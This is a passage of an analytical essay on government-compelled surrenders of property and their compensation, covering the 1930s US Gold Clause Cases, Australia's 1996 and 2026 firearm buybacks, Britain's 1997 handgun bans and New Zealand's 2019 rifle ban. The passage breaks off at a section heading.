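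The Court held that Nortz was not entitled to any more money. Hughes reasoned that a gold certificate was currency and promised a number of dollars, not a quantity of metal. Even if the Treasury had paid Nortz in coin, he would have had to return it immediately for the same amount in paper money. He had no license to keep the coin, could not export it and had no lawful market in which to sell it. Hughes added that on January 17 Roosevelt had not yet devalued the dollar. Nortz had therefore suffered no actual loss, and the Court of Claims, where he had sued, could not award nominal damages, a token sum for a wrong that causes no loss.

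In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a promise made by the government itself. John Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond from 1918, payable in "gold coin of the present standard of value." The government called the bond for repayment in April 1934, after the devaluation. Perry demanded gold or $16,931.25 in currency, and the Treasury offered $10,000.

Hughes held that Congress had exceeded its power by overriding the gold clause in the government's own bonds. The Constitution lets Congress borrow on the credit of the United States, and that credit would mean little if a later Congress could rewrite the terms. But Perry still lost, because he could recover only an actual loss and had not shown that $10,000 bought less than the gold coin would have in the restricted market where he could lawfully use it. Hughes thought paying him $16,931.25 would be an "unjustified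 enrichment."

The four justices who dissented in all three cases agreed with Hughes that Congress could not repudiate the government's bonds, so eight of the nine took that view. The ninth, Harlan Stone, voted against paying Perry but did not join that part of the opinion because he thought it pointless to assure Perry of an inviolable right while denying him any remedy. He also noticed a weakness in Hughes's reasoning. Perry had offered to accept paper money, which he could lawfully hold and spend. Only the joint resolution prevented the government from paying him the larger amount, and Hughes had just declared the resolution invalid for government bonds.

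### The question the Supreme Court left open

The Supreme Court did not rule on the seizure of gold coin in the Gold Clause Cases, although writers often claim that it upheld the seizure. None of the plaintiffs was suing over coin he had surrendered. Nortz came closest, since he had surrendered gold certificates under the Treasury's order, but his lawyers conceded that Congress could compel people to hand over all their gold and disputed only the price.

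Hughes remarked that nobody could successfully challenge the power to compel delivery. The remark strongly suggested how the Court would rule, but it was not a holding, since neither side had argued the point. The Court of Claims had also asked whether the forced exchange of certificates was a taking, but Hughes called that question academic and left it unanswered. McReynolds, writing for the dissenters in *Gold Clause Cases*, said that the demand for gold was "not now challenged" and that they had not considered it.

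Lower courts nevertheless treated the matter as settled. A year later, a federal appeals court cited *Norman* and *Nortz* as having upheld the whole act of March 9, 1933. The common claim is thus fairly accurate about the law owners faced in practice, but the Supreme Court never heard an owner of surrendered coin argue that the government had no right to it.

Some later critics deny that right. Holzer (2009) argues that when Congress passed the 1917 wartime statute behind the recall, it claimed a power over money that the Constitution had not granted and handed that power to the president. Woolsey had already addressed both complaints in his opinion. He reasoned that the Supreme Court had long allowed Congress to issue paper money, make it legal tender and tax rival banknotes out of circulation, and that control over private gold served the same purpose. On delegation, he held that Congress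 had set the policy and the penalties and left the details to officials. Accepting Holzer's first objection would require overturning much nineteenth-century law, which even the 1935 dissenters did not propose.

### The Swiss company's coins

Uebersee Finanz-Korporation, a Swiss company with no office in the United States, did own coin. In late February 1933 it acquired $20 gold pieces with a face value of $1,250,000, and on March 2 it stored them with Ladenburg, Thalmann & Co. in New York. In May it asked for permission to send them to Switzerland, where they would eventually have been worth more than $2.1 million.

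The Treasury answered in July that the surrender order of April 5 did not apply to foreign owners outside US jurisdiction, but that the export ban of April 20 prevented the coins from leaving. The company applied again in 1934. In May 1935 the Treasury refused and, under the Gold Reserve Act, demanded the coins in exchange for their face value. Ladenburg was loading them onto a truck when the company went to court to stop the delivery.

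The company lost its request for an injunction. In *Uebersee Finanz-Korporation Aktien Gesellschaft v. Rosen*, Augustus Hand (1936) ruled for the appeals court that the Gold Reserve Act covered all gold in the country, whoever owned it. He saw no reason for Congress to protect the gold supply against withdrawals by Americans while letting foreigners take theirs abroad. Citing *Nortz*, he held that the face value was lawful compensation because the company could neither sell the coins in the United States nor export them. Ladenburg still held the coins at the time of the ruling, but the decision left the company with no legal basis for keeping them from the Treasury.

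Foreign owners have a right to compensation. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a Russian company to sue for compensation after the government requisitioned its property under a wartime shipping law. The Uebersee case suggests that this right is no stronger than an American owner's. The decision in that case rested on the fact that the coins, and the firm holding them, were in New York.

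### The price before the ban or after it

In *Nortz* and *Uebersee*, the courts found no loss to the owner because the government had already banned the transactions in which the gold would have fetched more. Applied to other property, this argument would make the Fifth Amendment easy to evade. Suppose a machine sells for $1,000. On Monday the government bans its sale, use and export, which leaves only $50 of scrap value, and on Friday it orders owners to surrender it. If the government owes only the lawful price on Friday, it avoids paying $950 by acting in two steps.

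Nortz's lawyers made a similar point with an example from the First World War, when the government commandeered the entire output of some factories. They asked whether the government could have banned sales to anyone else and then claimed that its own offer was the only market price. McReynolds objected that the majority's approach would let the government "give with one hand and take away with the other," and that this would make default easy and safe.

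The objection is convincing in the case of the machine. If the ban and the surrender are parts of one plan, the owner should get the price from before the ban, and modern valuation rules generally ignore price changes that the government's own project causes. But the earlier price would not have helped the gold owners, because gold became more valuable after the ban.

| Basis for payment | Nortz, January 1934 | Uebersee, May 1935 |
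|---|---|---|
| Official price before the ban | $106,300 | $1,250,000 |
| Lawful value to the owner at surrender | $106,300 | $1,250,000 |
| Gold's value in an open market at surrender, according to the owner | $170,634 | over $2,100,000 |

The owners wanted the third price, and their best argument was that the government was paying that much to other people. On the day Nortz surrendered his certificates, it was buying newly mined American gold at $34.45 an ounce, so its claim that gold was worth only $20.67 in the United States did not hold for all sellers. But much of the increase came from the government's own policy of raising the gold price. If courts ignore losses that a government project causes, consistency suggests that they should also ignore gains, in which case Nortz got what he was owed.

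Uebersee had a better claim than Nortz. It had not disobeyed any surrender order, since the Treasury had told it that the April order did not apply. Hughes had also relied on the fact that the dollar was not yet devalued when Nortz surrendered his certificates, but by May 1935 the devaluation was more than a year old. Hand applied *Nortz* without discussing this difference.

Perry's case was different again because he had a contract. McReynolds argued that under a gold clause, a borrower who could not pay in gold owed the gold's value in currency, so the government could hardly excuse itself by making gold payment illegal. He added that the loss was easy to calculate. In June 1934 Congress had credited the Philippine government with $23.9 million to cover the effect of the devaluation on its deposits in American banks.

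Hughes replied that the clause existed to protect lenders from a fall in the value of money, and that Perry had not suffered one. According to a United Press Association report of the announcement, he explained that the dollars repaid in 1934 bought more than the dollars lent during the war. But the result depends on the starting date. Wholesale prices had risen since their low in early 1933, so by January 1934 it would have taken roughly $12,100 to buy what $10,000 bought at the low. This is more than Perry received, though much less than he demanded. McReynolds still seems to have the better argument about the contract, because the bond promised a weight of gold, with no reference to the cost of living.

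The majority had one more reason for denying the owners a free-market price, and it applies only to money. In *Ling Su Fan v. United States*, an earlier case about Philippine silver coins, the Supreme Court let the government ban exports even though the silver was worth more in Hong Kong. The Court reasoned that people own coins subject to limits that protect the currency, because the law makes coins legal tender and gives them part of their value. McReynolds accepted that a government could keep coins in the country without paying, but not that it could therefore make owners hand them over for whatever it chose to offer. Rifles and computer chips are not legal tender, so the government could not use this argument to justify paying their owners less than the price before a ban.

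## Australia's firearm surrenders of 1996 and 2026

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a former prison settlement in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal, state and territory police ministers adopted what is now called the National Firearms Agreement. It banned pump-action shotguns and all self-loading rifles and shotguns, which load the next round automatically after each shot. The ministers agreed to pay owners each gun's value in March 1996, the month before the massacre.

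The federal government had proposed banning only military-style self-loading guns, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The ministers extended the ban to the ordinary kinds that many farmers and hunters owned. In Victoria, the only state with a breakdown by type, nearly half of the guns surrendered were small-caliber "pea rifles" and almost all the rest were shotguns. Farmers and professional pest controllers could keep some of the banned types if their work required them.

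The federal government controlled gun imports, but only the states and territories could regulate ownership. Their ministers had discussed most of the measures they later adopted in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing. After Port Arthur, every state passed the necessary laws within about a year. Most ran the buyback and amnesty from October 1, 1996, to September 30, 1997.

### The "just terms" clause

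Section 51(xxxi) of the Australian Constitution allows the federal Parliament to acquire property only "on just terms." A federal seizure of the guns would certainly have required payment. But the clause does not bind the states, which banned and collected the guns, though people often cite it as the reason Australia had to pay for them. In 1951 the High Court rejected an argument that federal funding brought a state's compulsory land purchases under the clause. In 1988 voters heavily defeated an amendment that would have guaranteed fair terms from every government in the country.

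A state could therefore probably have banned the guns without paying. The federal government still had a good reason to fund compensation, since owners might have sued over a national scheme that used the states to avoid the clause. It also had a practical reason to pay, because some states had no gun register and their police depended on owners to come forward.

### The price list and the levy

A working group that included a gun importer, police and government valuers drew up a price list for about 340 new and used models. It took the prices from advertisements in gun magazines, importers' recommended retail prices and conversations with leading retailers. States could get an independent valuation for any gun worth more than A$2,500. Dealers received the published retail price for their stock and could also claim for lost business. The Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia, which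 opposed the new laws, surveyed its members, and about two-thirds of those who expressed an opinion were satisfied with what they had received.

The federal government raised the money through a one-year increase of 0.2 percentage points in the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps pay for public health care. Someone with a taxable income of A$30,000 paid an extra A$60. The tax office expected the increase to raise about A$490 million. The prime minister, John Howard, promised the states that the federal government would pay two-thirds of any compensation beyond the amount raised.

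By late 1997 the states had paid owners about A$304 million under the 1996 buyback, or roughly A$475 a gun. The federal government also gave the states about A$57 million for administration and spent A$4 million on publicity. Reuter and Mouzos put payments to dealers at A$50 million and list state payments to owners totalling A$325 million by 2001. The whole scheme therefore cost around A$435 million. A second national buyback, for handguns, followed in 2003. The two together cost just under A$628 million, according to InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017).

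The offer of money also led owners to hand in weapons that had been illegal for years, including machine guns, grenade launchers and rocket launchers. A federal official told the states to pay for all prohibited firearms. The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for Second World War aircraft cannon, for which Queensland was paying about A$2,500. One dealer claimed and received about A$2 million for five tons of machine-gun parts. The Australian National Audit Office found that at least A$7.5 million was spent on items the funding law did not cover, and Parliament had to amend the law afterward. South Australia and Western Australia accepted such weapons but refused to pay for them, which seems to have been the better policy.

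### How many guns came in

The auditors' national total was about 640,000 guns. State audits support the figures behind it. In *Gun Control in Tasmania*, Blake (2005) reported 34,564 prohibited guns, within 20 of Reuter and Mouzos's figure for that state. In *Number of Surrendered Firearms, 1996-1997*, Pearson (2000) reported 53,000 for Western Australia, about 3 percent more than Reuter and Mouzos did.

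Some writers use a total above 700,000, which probably comes from the figure of 758,471 in *Australian Firearm Amnesty, Buyback and Destruction Totals* (Alpers and Rossetti, 2016). Its tallies include guns that owners gave up without payment. Many of those were legal types, so they do not belong in the compliance rate.

### The competing estimates of the stock

Before the scheme began, senior officials added up the states' estimates and got a total of about 1.5 million banned guns, though they acknowledged that some of the state figures were uncertain. If the total was right, compliance was only 43 percent, near the bottom of the published range.

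The federal Attorney-General's Department also commissioned telephone surveys. The third, in mid-1997, reached about 2,400 people and suggested that some 650,000 Australians had owned a banned gun when the scheme began. About 27 percent of these owners said they still had one, so about 73 percent had complied with three months of the scheme left. Of the remaining owners, 84 percent said they would probably surrender theirs.

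These answers do not fit the records well. About 480,000 people said they no longer had any banned guns, but the states had collected only about 450,000 guns by then, and many owners had more than one. Scaling up from those figures also gives an original stock of just over 600,000 guns, fewer than the states eventually received. The sample was so small that chance alone could put the estimated number of owners off by 100,000 in either direction.

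Import records give only a minimum for the number of banned guns imported, because the customs categories did not match the ban. From 1988 to 1997 Australia imported about 51,000 military-style guns, nearly two-thirds of them in 1993 and 1994. Most of the surrendered guns must therefore have been older or less military in style.

The best record comes from the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the territory around Canberra, which had registered 3,800 guns of the banned types. By the end of the scheme, only 144 of these were outstanding, held by 137 owners, a compliance rate of 96 percent. Owners surrendered 5,380 guns in all, so at least 1,700 were not among the 3,800. The police knew the registered owner of every missing registered gun, but the territory was small and had been running its own buyback since the early 1990s.

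Tasmania's police estimated that owners had handed in 90 percent. Gun Control Australia, an advocacy group, suggested about 50 percent for New South Wales and Queensland, where shooters' organizations were politically stronger.

Another estimate uses Victoria's register, where the banned types made up 29 percent of the guns. If they made up the same share of the 3.2 million guns that Australians probably owned in 1996, about 940,000 were eligible and compliance was 68 percent.

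| Area | Basis of the estimate | Eligible stock | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | State estimates added together, 1996 | 1.5 million guns | 43% |
| Australia | Federal telephone survey, mid-1997 | 650,000 owners | 73% of owners, before the final months |
| Australia | Victoria's banned share applied to all guns | 940,000 guns | 68% |
| New South Wales and Queensland | Gun Control Australia | 570,000 guns (implied) | about 50% |
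| Tasmania | State police | 38,000 guns (implied) | 90% |
| ACT | Register | 3,800 guns | 96% |

The 1.5 million figure looks too high, because it would mean that almost half of all Australian guns were self-loaders or pump-action shotguns. The state estimates imply a smaller number. Combining those for Tasmania, the ACT, New South Wales and Queensland with Victoria's rate for registered guns gives about 60 percent compliance across the five, which collected four-fifths of the national total. A national rate of 60 to 70 percent is therefore the most plausible, though it depends heavily on the 50 percent figure for the two big states, which seems to have been little more than an informed guess.

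The federal government never set a target for the scheme. Officials told the auditors that the data were too poor to set one, and the auditors replied that a properly designed survey would have given officials something to measure progress against. The Attorney-General's Department nevertheless called the scheme an outstanding success.

### Guns kept and guns replaced

If owners surrendered 60 to 70 percent of the banned guns, roughly 275,000 to 425,000 were not surrendered. Some owners kept theirs legally, since farmers and pest controllers could get permission to keep certain types. Other guns had probably rusted away or left the country. It is hard to tell how many remained hidden. In South Australia, reported thefts of the most restricted class of guns fell from 280 in 1996–97 to fewer than ten two years later. There may have been few left to steal, or owners may not have wanted to report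 the theft of a gun they should have surrendered.

Guns continued to turn up after the buyback. In the three years after 2001, people in Tasmania surrendered more than 5,600 firearms, equal to about a sixth of the state's buyback total, though Blake does not say how many were of the banned types. The first version of Queensland's law also had a loophole that let owners take "inoperable" guns off the register. Two dealers sold a substantial number in that condition, and buyers reassembled them in other states. Queensland later closed the loophole.

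Many owners replaced what they had given up. Imports of ordinary rifles and shotguns rose from about 34,000 in 1995 to 59,000 in each of the next two years. If imports had stayed at the 1995 level, about 50,000 fewer guns would have entered the country over those two years, or one for every thirteen surrendered. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since imports had been even higher in 1990. Owners could also buy legal guns second-hand, and import records would not include those purchases.

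Australians now legally own a record 4.1 million firearms, according to the NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW*. That is more than before Port Arthur, but the population has grown faster, so the number of guns per 100 people has fallen from roughly 17 in 1996 to about 15 today, not counting illegal ones. The 1996 agreement greatly reduced the number of self-loading guns but did not limit how many other guns a licensed person could buy. The shares of homicides and suicides involving guns fell after 1996, but both had already been falling, and Reuter and Mouzos could not show that the buyback was responsible.

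### Limiting the number of guns per person

On December 14, 2025, a father and son shot and killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father, Sajid Akram, legally owned six guns. Ten days later the New South Wales Parliament passed a law that limits how many guns each license holder may have.

The limit is four guns for recreational hunters and ten for farmers, target shooters, professional pest controllers and people who need guns for work. Collectors and dealers have no limit. The law also prohibits belt-fed guns, tightens the rules for several fast-loading types and restricts most licenses to Australian citizens. But most of the guns above the limit are types that remain legal, so one owner may lawfully keep a rifle that would put another over the limit.

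With a good register, the number of guns eligible for surrender is easier to calculate under a cap than it was under the 1996 ban. Officials subtract the limit from each owner's holdings and add up the excess. For example, if the limit is four and three recreational hunters own 3, 6 and 14 guns, the excess is 0, 2 and 10, for a total of 12. *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*, an August 2026 statement by federal and state leaders Albanese, Minns and colleagues, said the limits and new classifications affected up to 274,000 registered guns, about 24 percent of the state's total. About 50,000 license holders own these guns, an average of five or six each.

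The number of guns over the limit could fall before anyone surrenders one. An owner who qualifies under more than one category gets the highest limit. If the three hunters all took up target shooting and their licenses reflected it, their limit would rise to ten and the excess would fall from 12 guns to 4. Similarly, after 1996, when membership of a shooting club became an accepted reason for owning a gun, the Sporting Shooters' Association grew from 42,000 members in April 1996 to about 115,000 in early 2002. Owners may also be able to comply by selling surplus guns to license holders who are below their limits, which would not reduce the total number of guns.

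A cap also lets owners choose which guns to give up, and most will presumably keep their best ones. Compliance is therefore less painful than in 1996, when an owner might have had to surrender a favorite rifle, and the government will tend to collect old guns that people seldom used. This hardly matters if the aim is to prevent large arsenals. But an attacker doesn't need many guns, and Akram's six would have been within the limit for a target shooter.

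### What owners will receive

The first phase pays a fixed amount for each type of gun, from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver or a centerfire rifle (the more powerful of the two common kinds of rifle). Buying all 274,000 guns at these rates would cost between A$123 million and A$274 million. In the second phase, due to start in early 2027, owners of guns worth at least A$3,000 can pay for an individual valuation and receive up to A$10,000.

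Owners of guns worth between A$1,000 and A$3,000 receive less than market value. A centerfire rifle that would sell for A$2,500 brings only A$1,000, whereas the 1996 scheme was designed to pay market value for each model. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996–97, so the average payment then would be worth about A$1,000 today, close to the highest fixed payment now. Owners can avoid the worst losses by surrendering cheaper guns, for which the fixed rate may be generous, but someone with a dozen valuable rifles and a limit of four must surrender at least eight of them.

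Illegal guns do not qualify for payment this time. The Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme* directs people who have them to a permanent, unpaid amnesty.

### The first month

Owners surrendered 1,949 guns in November 2026 and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to the latest figures, reported in Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these are about 4 percent of the 274,000.

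The number of guns surrendered is a poor measure of owners' willingness to give them up, because the police could not have taken many more. *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) reported that only six police stations were accepting guns, each with up to four appointments a day. That allowed about 500 appointments over the month's 21 weekdays. Applicants were offering an average of about four guns each, so fully booked stations would have received around 2,000 guns, almost exactly the number surrendered.

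Another 34 stations opened on December 1. If all 40 worked at November's pace, they would collect about 13,000 guns a month. Collecting 274,000 in a year would take nearly 23,000 a month, so the police will need more appointments as well as willing owners. More stations are due to join in January. The 1996 scheme also collected guns faster at the end than at the start, with about 30 percent arriving in the final quarter.

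Owners have several reasons to wait. The ownership limits are not yet in force, and the state has not announced a start date. The government has not finished the rules on who may keep more than ten guns. Under the draft, target shooters could apply but farmers could not, even though the police minister, Yasmin Catley, cited farmers with several properties as an example of people who might need more. Owners of expensive guns have to wait for the second phase. The law may also be repealed. Opponents are trying to repeal the reforms at both state and federal level, according to the New England Times' *NSW gun buyback announced amid state and federal repeal push* (2026), and New South Wales holds an election in March 2027.

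The buyback is due to stay open for twelve months, until about November 2027, but its closing date is not a legal deadline for getting under the limit. Field & Game Australia (2026), a hunters' association, warned its members in September not to treat it as one and to avoid irreversible decisions until the details were settled. The state's guidance for owners does not specify a penalty for exceeding the limit. For now, owners are surrendering guns before they are required to, which makes the scheme closer to a voluntary buyback than to the compulsory surrender of 1996.

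The law may already have had some effect. The Australia Institute, a think tank that supports the scheme, reported on its website The Point that dealers' sales in New South Wales had fallen from about 5,000 guns a month in 2025 to 2,000. The number of guns in the state had declined for the first time in decades. But applications to acquire guns jumped in December 2025 and were still running at about 5,000 a month.

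The police should eventually find a cap easier to enforce than the 1996 ban, because the register shows who is above the limit. They have already written to those owners. Since July 2026 the state has issued licenses for no more than two years instead of five, according to the NSW Police Force's *Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2025*. The shorter term lets officials check more often.

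### Why most of the country stayed out

The federal government announced a national buyback after the Bondi shooting, but only New South Wales and the ACT, which have about 27 percent of the country's legally owned guns, have joined. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reported that Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory, all with conservative governments, declined. Every other state has either set up its own scheme or ruled one out.

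The plan stalled because governments could not agree on who would pay or how to run it, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). The federal government covered the full cost in 1996 from its levy, but in 2026 it offered New South Wales only half of the compensation and administration costs and agreed to pay for destroying the guns. It is paying 75 percent for the ACT, according to SBS News' *ACT signs on to federal firearms buyback scheme* (2026), but only about 1,000 license holders there are likely to be affected.

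A state that joins the buyback must also face angry gun owners, and federal money only partly makes up for that. Party politics made this easier in 1996. Howard was a conservative, and so were the leaders of every state and territory except New South Wales. Anthony Albanese leads a Labor government, and conservative state leaders have less to gain from helping him. Full federal funding might not have won them over, but offering to pay only half the cost gave them an easy reason to refuse.

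The federal government could not overrule the states, because ownership is still a matter for state law. A national surrender order that depends on regional governments for its laws, registers and police can fail in any region that refuses, as Canada's government has found with its provinces. It may be less effective even in the regions that take part. A New South Wales owner with six surplus rifles might be able to sell them lawfully to a license holder in Queensland, where the New South Wales limit does not apply, and the number of guns in Australia would not change.

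## Britain's handguns in 1997 and New Zealand's rifles in 2019

Britain banned handguns in 1997 and New Zealand banned many semi-automatic rifles in 2019, each in response to a mass shooting. Both governments paid owners close to market value and gave them months to comply. The main difference was that British police had a certificate on file for every lawful handgun and its owner, while New Zealand's police licensed gun owners but kept no record of most of their guns.

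### Two British Acts in one year

In March 1996 a man walked into a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, with four legally held handguns and 743 rounds of ammunition, and killed 16 children and a teacher. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, preferred to let shooters keep multi-shot pistols if they could store them disassembled. If that proved unworkable, he thought only clubs should own handguns. On October 16, 1996, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, announced that the government would ban all larger-caliber handguns.

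The Firearms (Amendment) Act 1997 made large-caliber handguns illegal from July 1, and owners had until September 30 to dispose of them. Shooters could still use .22 and other small-caliber pistols if they kept them in licensed clubs. After Labour won that year's general election, the new Parliament banned those pistols too. The Firearms (Amendment) (No. 2) Act 1997 became law on November 27, and owners had to hand in the pistols in February 1998.

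The two Acts covered any firearm with a barrel under 30 centimeters or a total length under 60, apart from air weapons, muzzle-loaders and signaling devices. An officer could therefore identify nearly all the banned guns by measuring them.

Owners could give up small-caliber pistols during the first surrender, before the second ban had passed, for a payment calculated in the same way. Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, shows that owners voluntarily handed in 26,371 of them in 1997 and another 19,183 under the second Act. Owners therefore surrendered 58 percent of these pistols while they were still legal. They could see that a ban was likely, and waiting would not have earned them a better price.

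### Flat rate, list price or valuation

Owners could choose how the government valued each gun. Alun Michael, the minister in charge, set out the three options in a debate in Hansard (1997):

- Option A paid a flat £150 for any large-caliber handgun, whatever its make, age or condition. The later rate for small-caliber pistols was £100.
- Option B paid a listed price, which was the advertised price of a new gun just before October 16, 1996, minus 25 percent for depreciation.
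- Option C paid an individual valuation for guns that were not on the list or differed markedly from those on it. The owner had to supply evidence, and the government normally deducted the same 25 percent.

An owner would receive £300 under Option B for a pistol that cost £400 new, and £150 under Option A for a worn-out one worth £40. The flat rate overpaid for poor guns by design, but it avoided the expense of disputes over their value. Michael called the compensation generous in at least some cases.

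The valuation date was more contentious. Roger Gale, a Conservative member of Parliament, objected that handgun prices had already fallen between the Dunblane shooting and October, according to Hansard's *Compensation scheme for firearms dealers*. Howard replied that he had chosen the day before any announcement to keep the legislation from affecting prices. Gale had a point, since buyers could guess in March that a ban might follow, and Australia had used prices from the month before its massacre. Another member, Michael Colvin, said that two revolvers belonging to Parliament's own shooting club were listed at £225 each in the draft, although a gun magazine valued them at £386. Even after a 25 percent deduction, the magazine's figure comes to about £290. Howard answered that the list was still a draft and that owners could submit their own valuations.

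The British government paid only for guns that people lawfully held, or had contracted to buy, by a cutoff date. The cutoff was October 16, 1996, for large-caliber handguns and May 14, 1997, for small-caliber pistols. Each claim had to match a certificate or a dealer's registration, so nobody could profit by acquiring guns after the cutoff, and owners of illegal handguns received nothing. Some Australian states, by contrast, had paid for machine guns and aircraft cannon. Britain also paid for holsters, reloading equipment and other accessories that had no use with a legal gun.

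### Slow payments and an audit

The first estimate of the cost was £24 million. The Independent reported that by the time the second bill appeared, the Home Office expected to pay at least £150 million. By December 1999 the forecast had fallen to £90.2 million, or about £556 for each handgun, including accessories and ammunition (Hansard, 1999).

Payment was slow. The opposition had asked for a promise to settle flat-rate and list-price claims within 30 days, but Michael would commit only to a target of 18 months for all claims. In April 1998 the Home Office was working on flat-rate and list-price claims that the police had received 27 weeks earlier, according to Hansard (1998). The average wait since the scheme opened was just over 15 weeks. By the start of 1999, when the 18 months were up, the Home Office had paid about £67 million, roughly three-quarters of the eventual total.

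Individual valuations caused the longest delays. By April 1998 the Home Office had fully paid more than 27,000 people under each of the first two options but only 261 under Option C. A year later about 250 claims were still held up, mainly because Option C claimants had not supplied the necessary evidence of value, according to a minister in Hansard (1999). At the end of October 1999 the government had paid 74,597 claims and had 966 outstanding, according to Hansard (1999). It had made offers on 800 of those and was waiting for the owners to accept.

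The delays also affected security, because the police could not destroy a gun until the government had settled the claim for it. The opposition spokesman, David Maclean, had warned about leaving large numbers of handguns in police stores, and the police were still storing some in May 1999.

The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, examined the scheme while it was running. Hansard (1998) records that the office's auditors briefed the Home Office on January 22, 1998, and that the Home Office wrote to chief police officers a week later about how to administer the scheme. The auditors checked how the police received and disposed of the guns, and were satisfied with the arrangements. Their approval concerned the handling of guns that had reached a police station, so it is little evidence about any guns that were not handed in.

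In May 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a person who handed in a handgun with a completed claim form could sue for payment in a county court, according to *David Robert Steed v Secretary of State for the Home Office* (2000), a case note by the LCCSA, a solicitors' association. Frederick Campbell had no such assurance in 1933. If he had surrendered his gold bars on the president's order, he might have had no right to be paid.

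### How complete the British surrender was

Owners surrendered 162,198 handguns in England, Wales and Scotland. Before the surrender began, The Independent gave estimates of 160,000 large-caliber handguns and 40,000 small-caliber ones.

| Type | Estimated stock | Surrendered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-caliber | 160,000 | 116,644 | 73% |
| Small-caliber | 40,000 | 45,554 | 114% |
| All handguns | 200,000 | 162,198 | 81% |

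The 114 percent shows that the estimate for small-caliber pistols was too low, and the estimate for large calibers may have been wrong too. Every lawful handgun was on a certificate, but local police forces held the files, and nobody seems to have produced a reliable national total from them.

The owners of the 43,000 or so missing large-caliber handguns may still have complied with the law. They could lawfully sell their guns, store them permanently abroad, or have them deactivated and keep them at home. The count of 162,198 surrendered guns includes none of these, and the Home Office kept no central record of the guns that people did not surrender.

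The best evidence on compliance comes from local police records. From October 1, 1997, the national association of chief police officers advised its members to go through their certificates and check on each holder who had not surrendered a gun. Home Office officials then asked a small number of forces for their results, and each said it had accounted for all the guns on record. If those forces were typical, compliance among certificate holders was close to 100 percent, well above the 81 percent in the table. However, the sample was small, and the forces were reporting on their own work.

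### Why the dealers lost

Dealers received what they had paid for their stock plus 25 percent, but nothing for lost profits or for machinery that only made handguns. The House of Lords, Parliament's upper chamber, had tried to change this by amending the first bill to give dealers a year's after-tax profit on the part of their business that the ban affected.

Howard asked the House of Commons to reject the amendment. He argued that governments had never paid for business losses when they tightened the rules on transport, medicines, chemicals or pollution, and that doing so would limit future safety laws. Sir Patrick Cormack, a member of his own party, challenged him to name one legitimate industry that Parliament had destroyed without compensation. Howard listed earlier gun bans, including those on automatic weapons in 1934 and self-loading rifles in 1988. Those bans gave gun dealers reason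 to expect new restrictions, but they didn't really answer Cormack's challenge. The Act as passed gave dealers nothing for lost business, although Australia had let its dealers claim for it.

The dealers brought claims under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 1 of its first protocol protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, but lets governments control how people use their property when this serves the general interest. Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited, a gun wholesaler founded in 1947, had made 30 percent of its sales from handguns and related products. It complained that the ban had destroyed part of the value of its business.

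The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000). It reasoned that future income is not a possession until a business has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. Goodwill, the value of a firm's reputation and customers, can be a possession. But the company had measured its goodwill by its profits, so a large part of its claim was for future income.

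The court then classed any remaining loss as a control of use, since nobody had taken over the company's assets. This favored the government, which argued that a control of use normally carries no right to compensation. The company could succeed only by showing that it had borne an "individual and excessive burden." The judges thought it had not, because the company had always worked under firearms controls, most of its trade was still lawful and it kept its premises. It had also received £890,000 for its stock, including the 25 percent above cost.

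Eight months later the court considered twelve businesses and traders, some of which had depended almost entirely on handguns. Leeds Firearms International, which did 95 percent of its business in handguns, had closed before the ban began. The Lincolnshire Shooting Centre's indoor range was suitable only for handguns, and weekly sales at its shop had fallen from £2,500 to £250. Viking Arms, a distributor, estimated that it had lost £2 million in goodwill and £445,000 a year in profit.

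These applicants lost too, unanimously. In *Denimark Limited and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the court gave Parliament wide discretion over which losses to compensate. It reasoned that safety laws inevitably hurt many kinds of business to different degrees, and that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "manifestly arbitrary or unreasonable." The court also repeated that gun businesses could not legitimately expect any particular type of firearm to remain legal. This last point is uncomfortable because it implies that the longer a government has regulated a trade, the less it owes for closing it.

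Almost 1,900 shooters had already failed with a different claim, for compensation for the loss of their sport. In *R.C. and Others v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, held that a hobby is not a possession.

None of these decisions settled whether Britain could have collected the handguns without paying for them, because the applicants complained about lost trade and recreation rather than about payment for the guns. Howard told Parliament that taxpayers broadly do compensate people when a law deprives them of property, and that this principle underpinned Britain's obligations under the convention.

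### New Zealand's missing register

New Zealand once registered guns, but a 1973 check found that 66 percent of the entries were inaccurate in some respect, and officials later decided that a paper register cost more than it was worth. The Arms Act 1983 licensed people instead and required registration only for pistols and a few other types. The Office of the Auditor-General recounts this history in its audit of the 2019 surrender.

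In 1992, after a mass shooting at Aramoana, Parliament began requiring the endorsement for military-style semi-automatics. Police still kept no record of other semi-automatic rifles. An owner could turn one into a military-style gun by attaching a large magazine, which the law did not regulate. A 1997 review recommended banning the military-style guns and buying them back, but Parliament did not do so until 2019.

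On March 15, 2019, attacks at two mosques in Christchurch killed 51 people. The government reclassified some semi-automatics six days later, and Parliament almost unanimously passed the ban on April 11. Officials had three days to analyze about 13,000 public submissions. The ban covered magazines and parts as well as guns. Centerfire semi-automatics made up 63 percent of the guns that people other than dealers later handed in, and another 22 percent were rifles that could fire at least 11 rounds from one magazine.

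The police did not fully know which firearms they were buying. Their first price list, published on June 20, covered 314, and by late October they had added 140 more.

### Paying by condition

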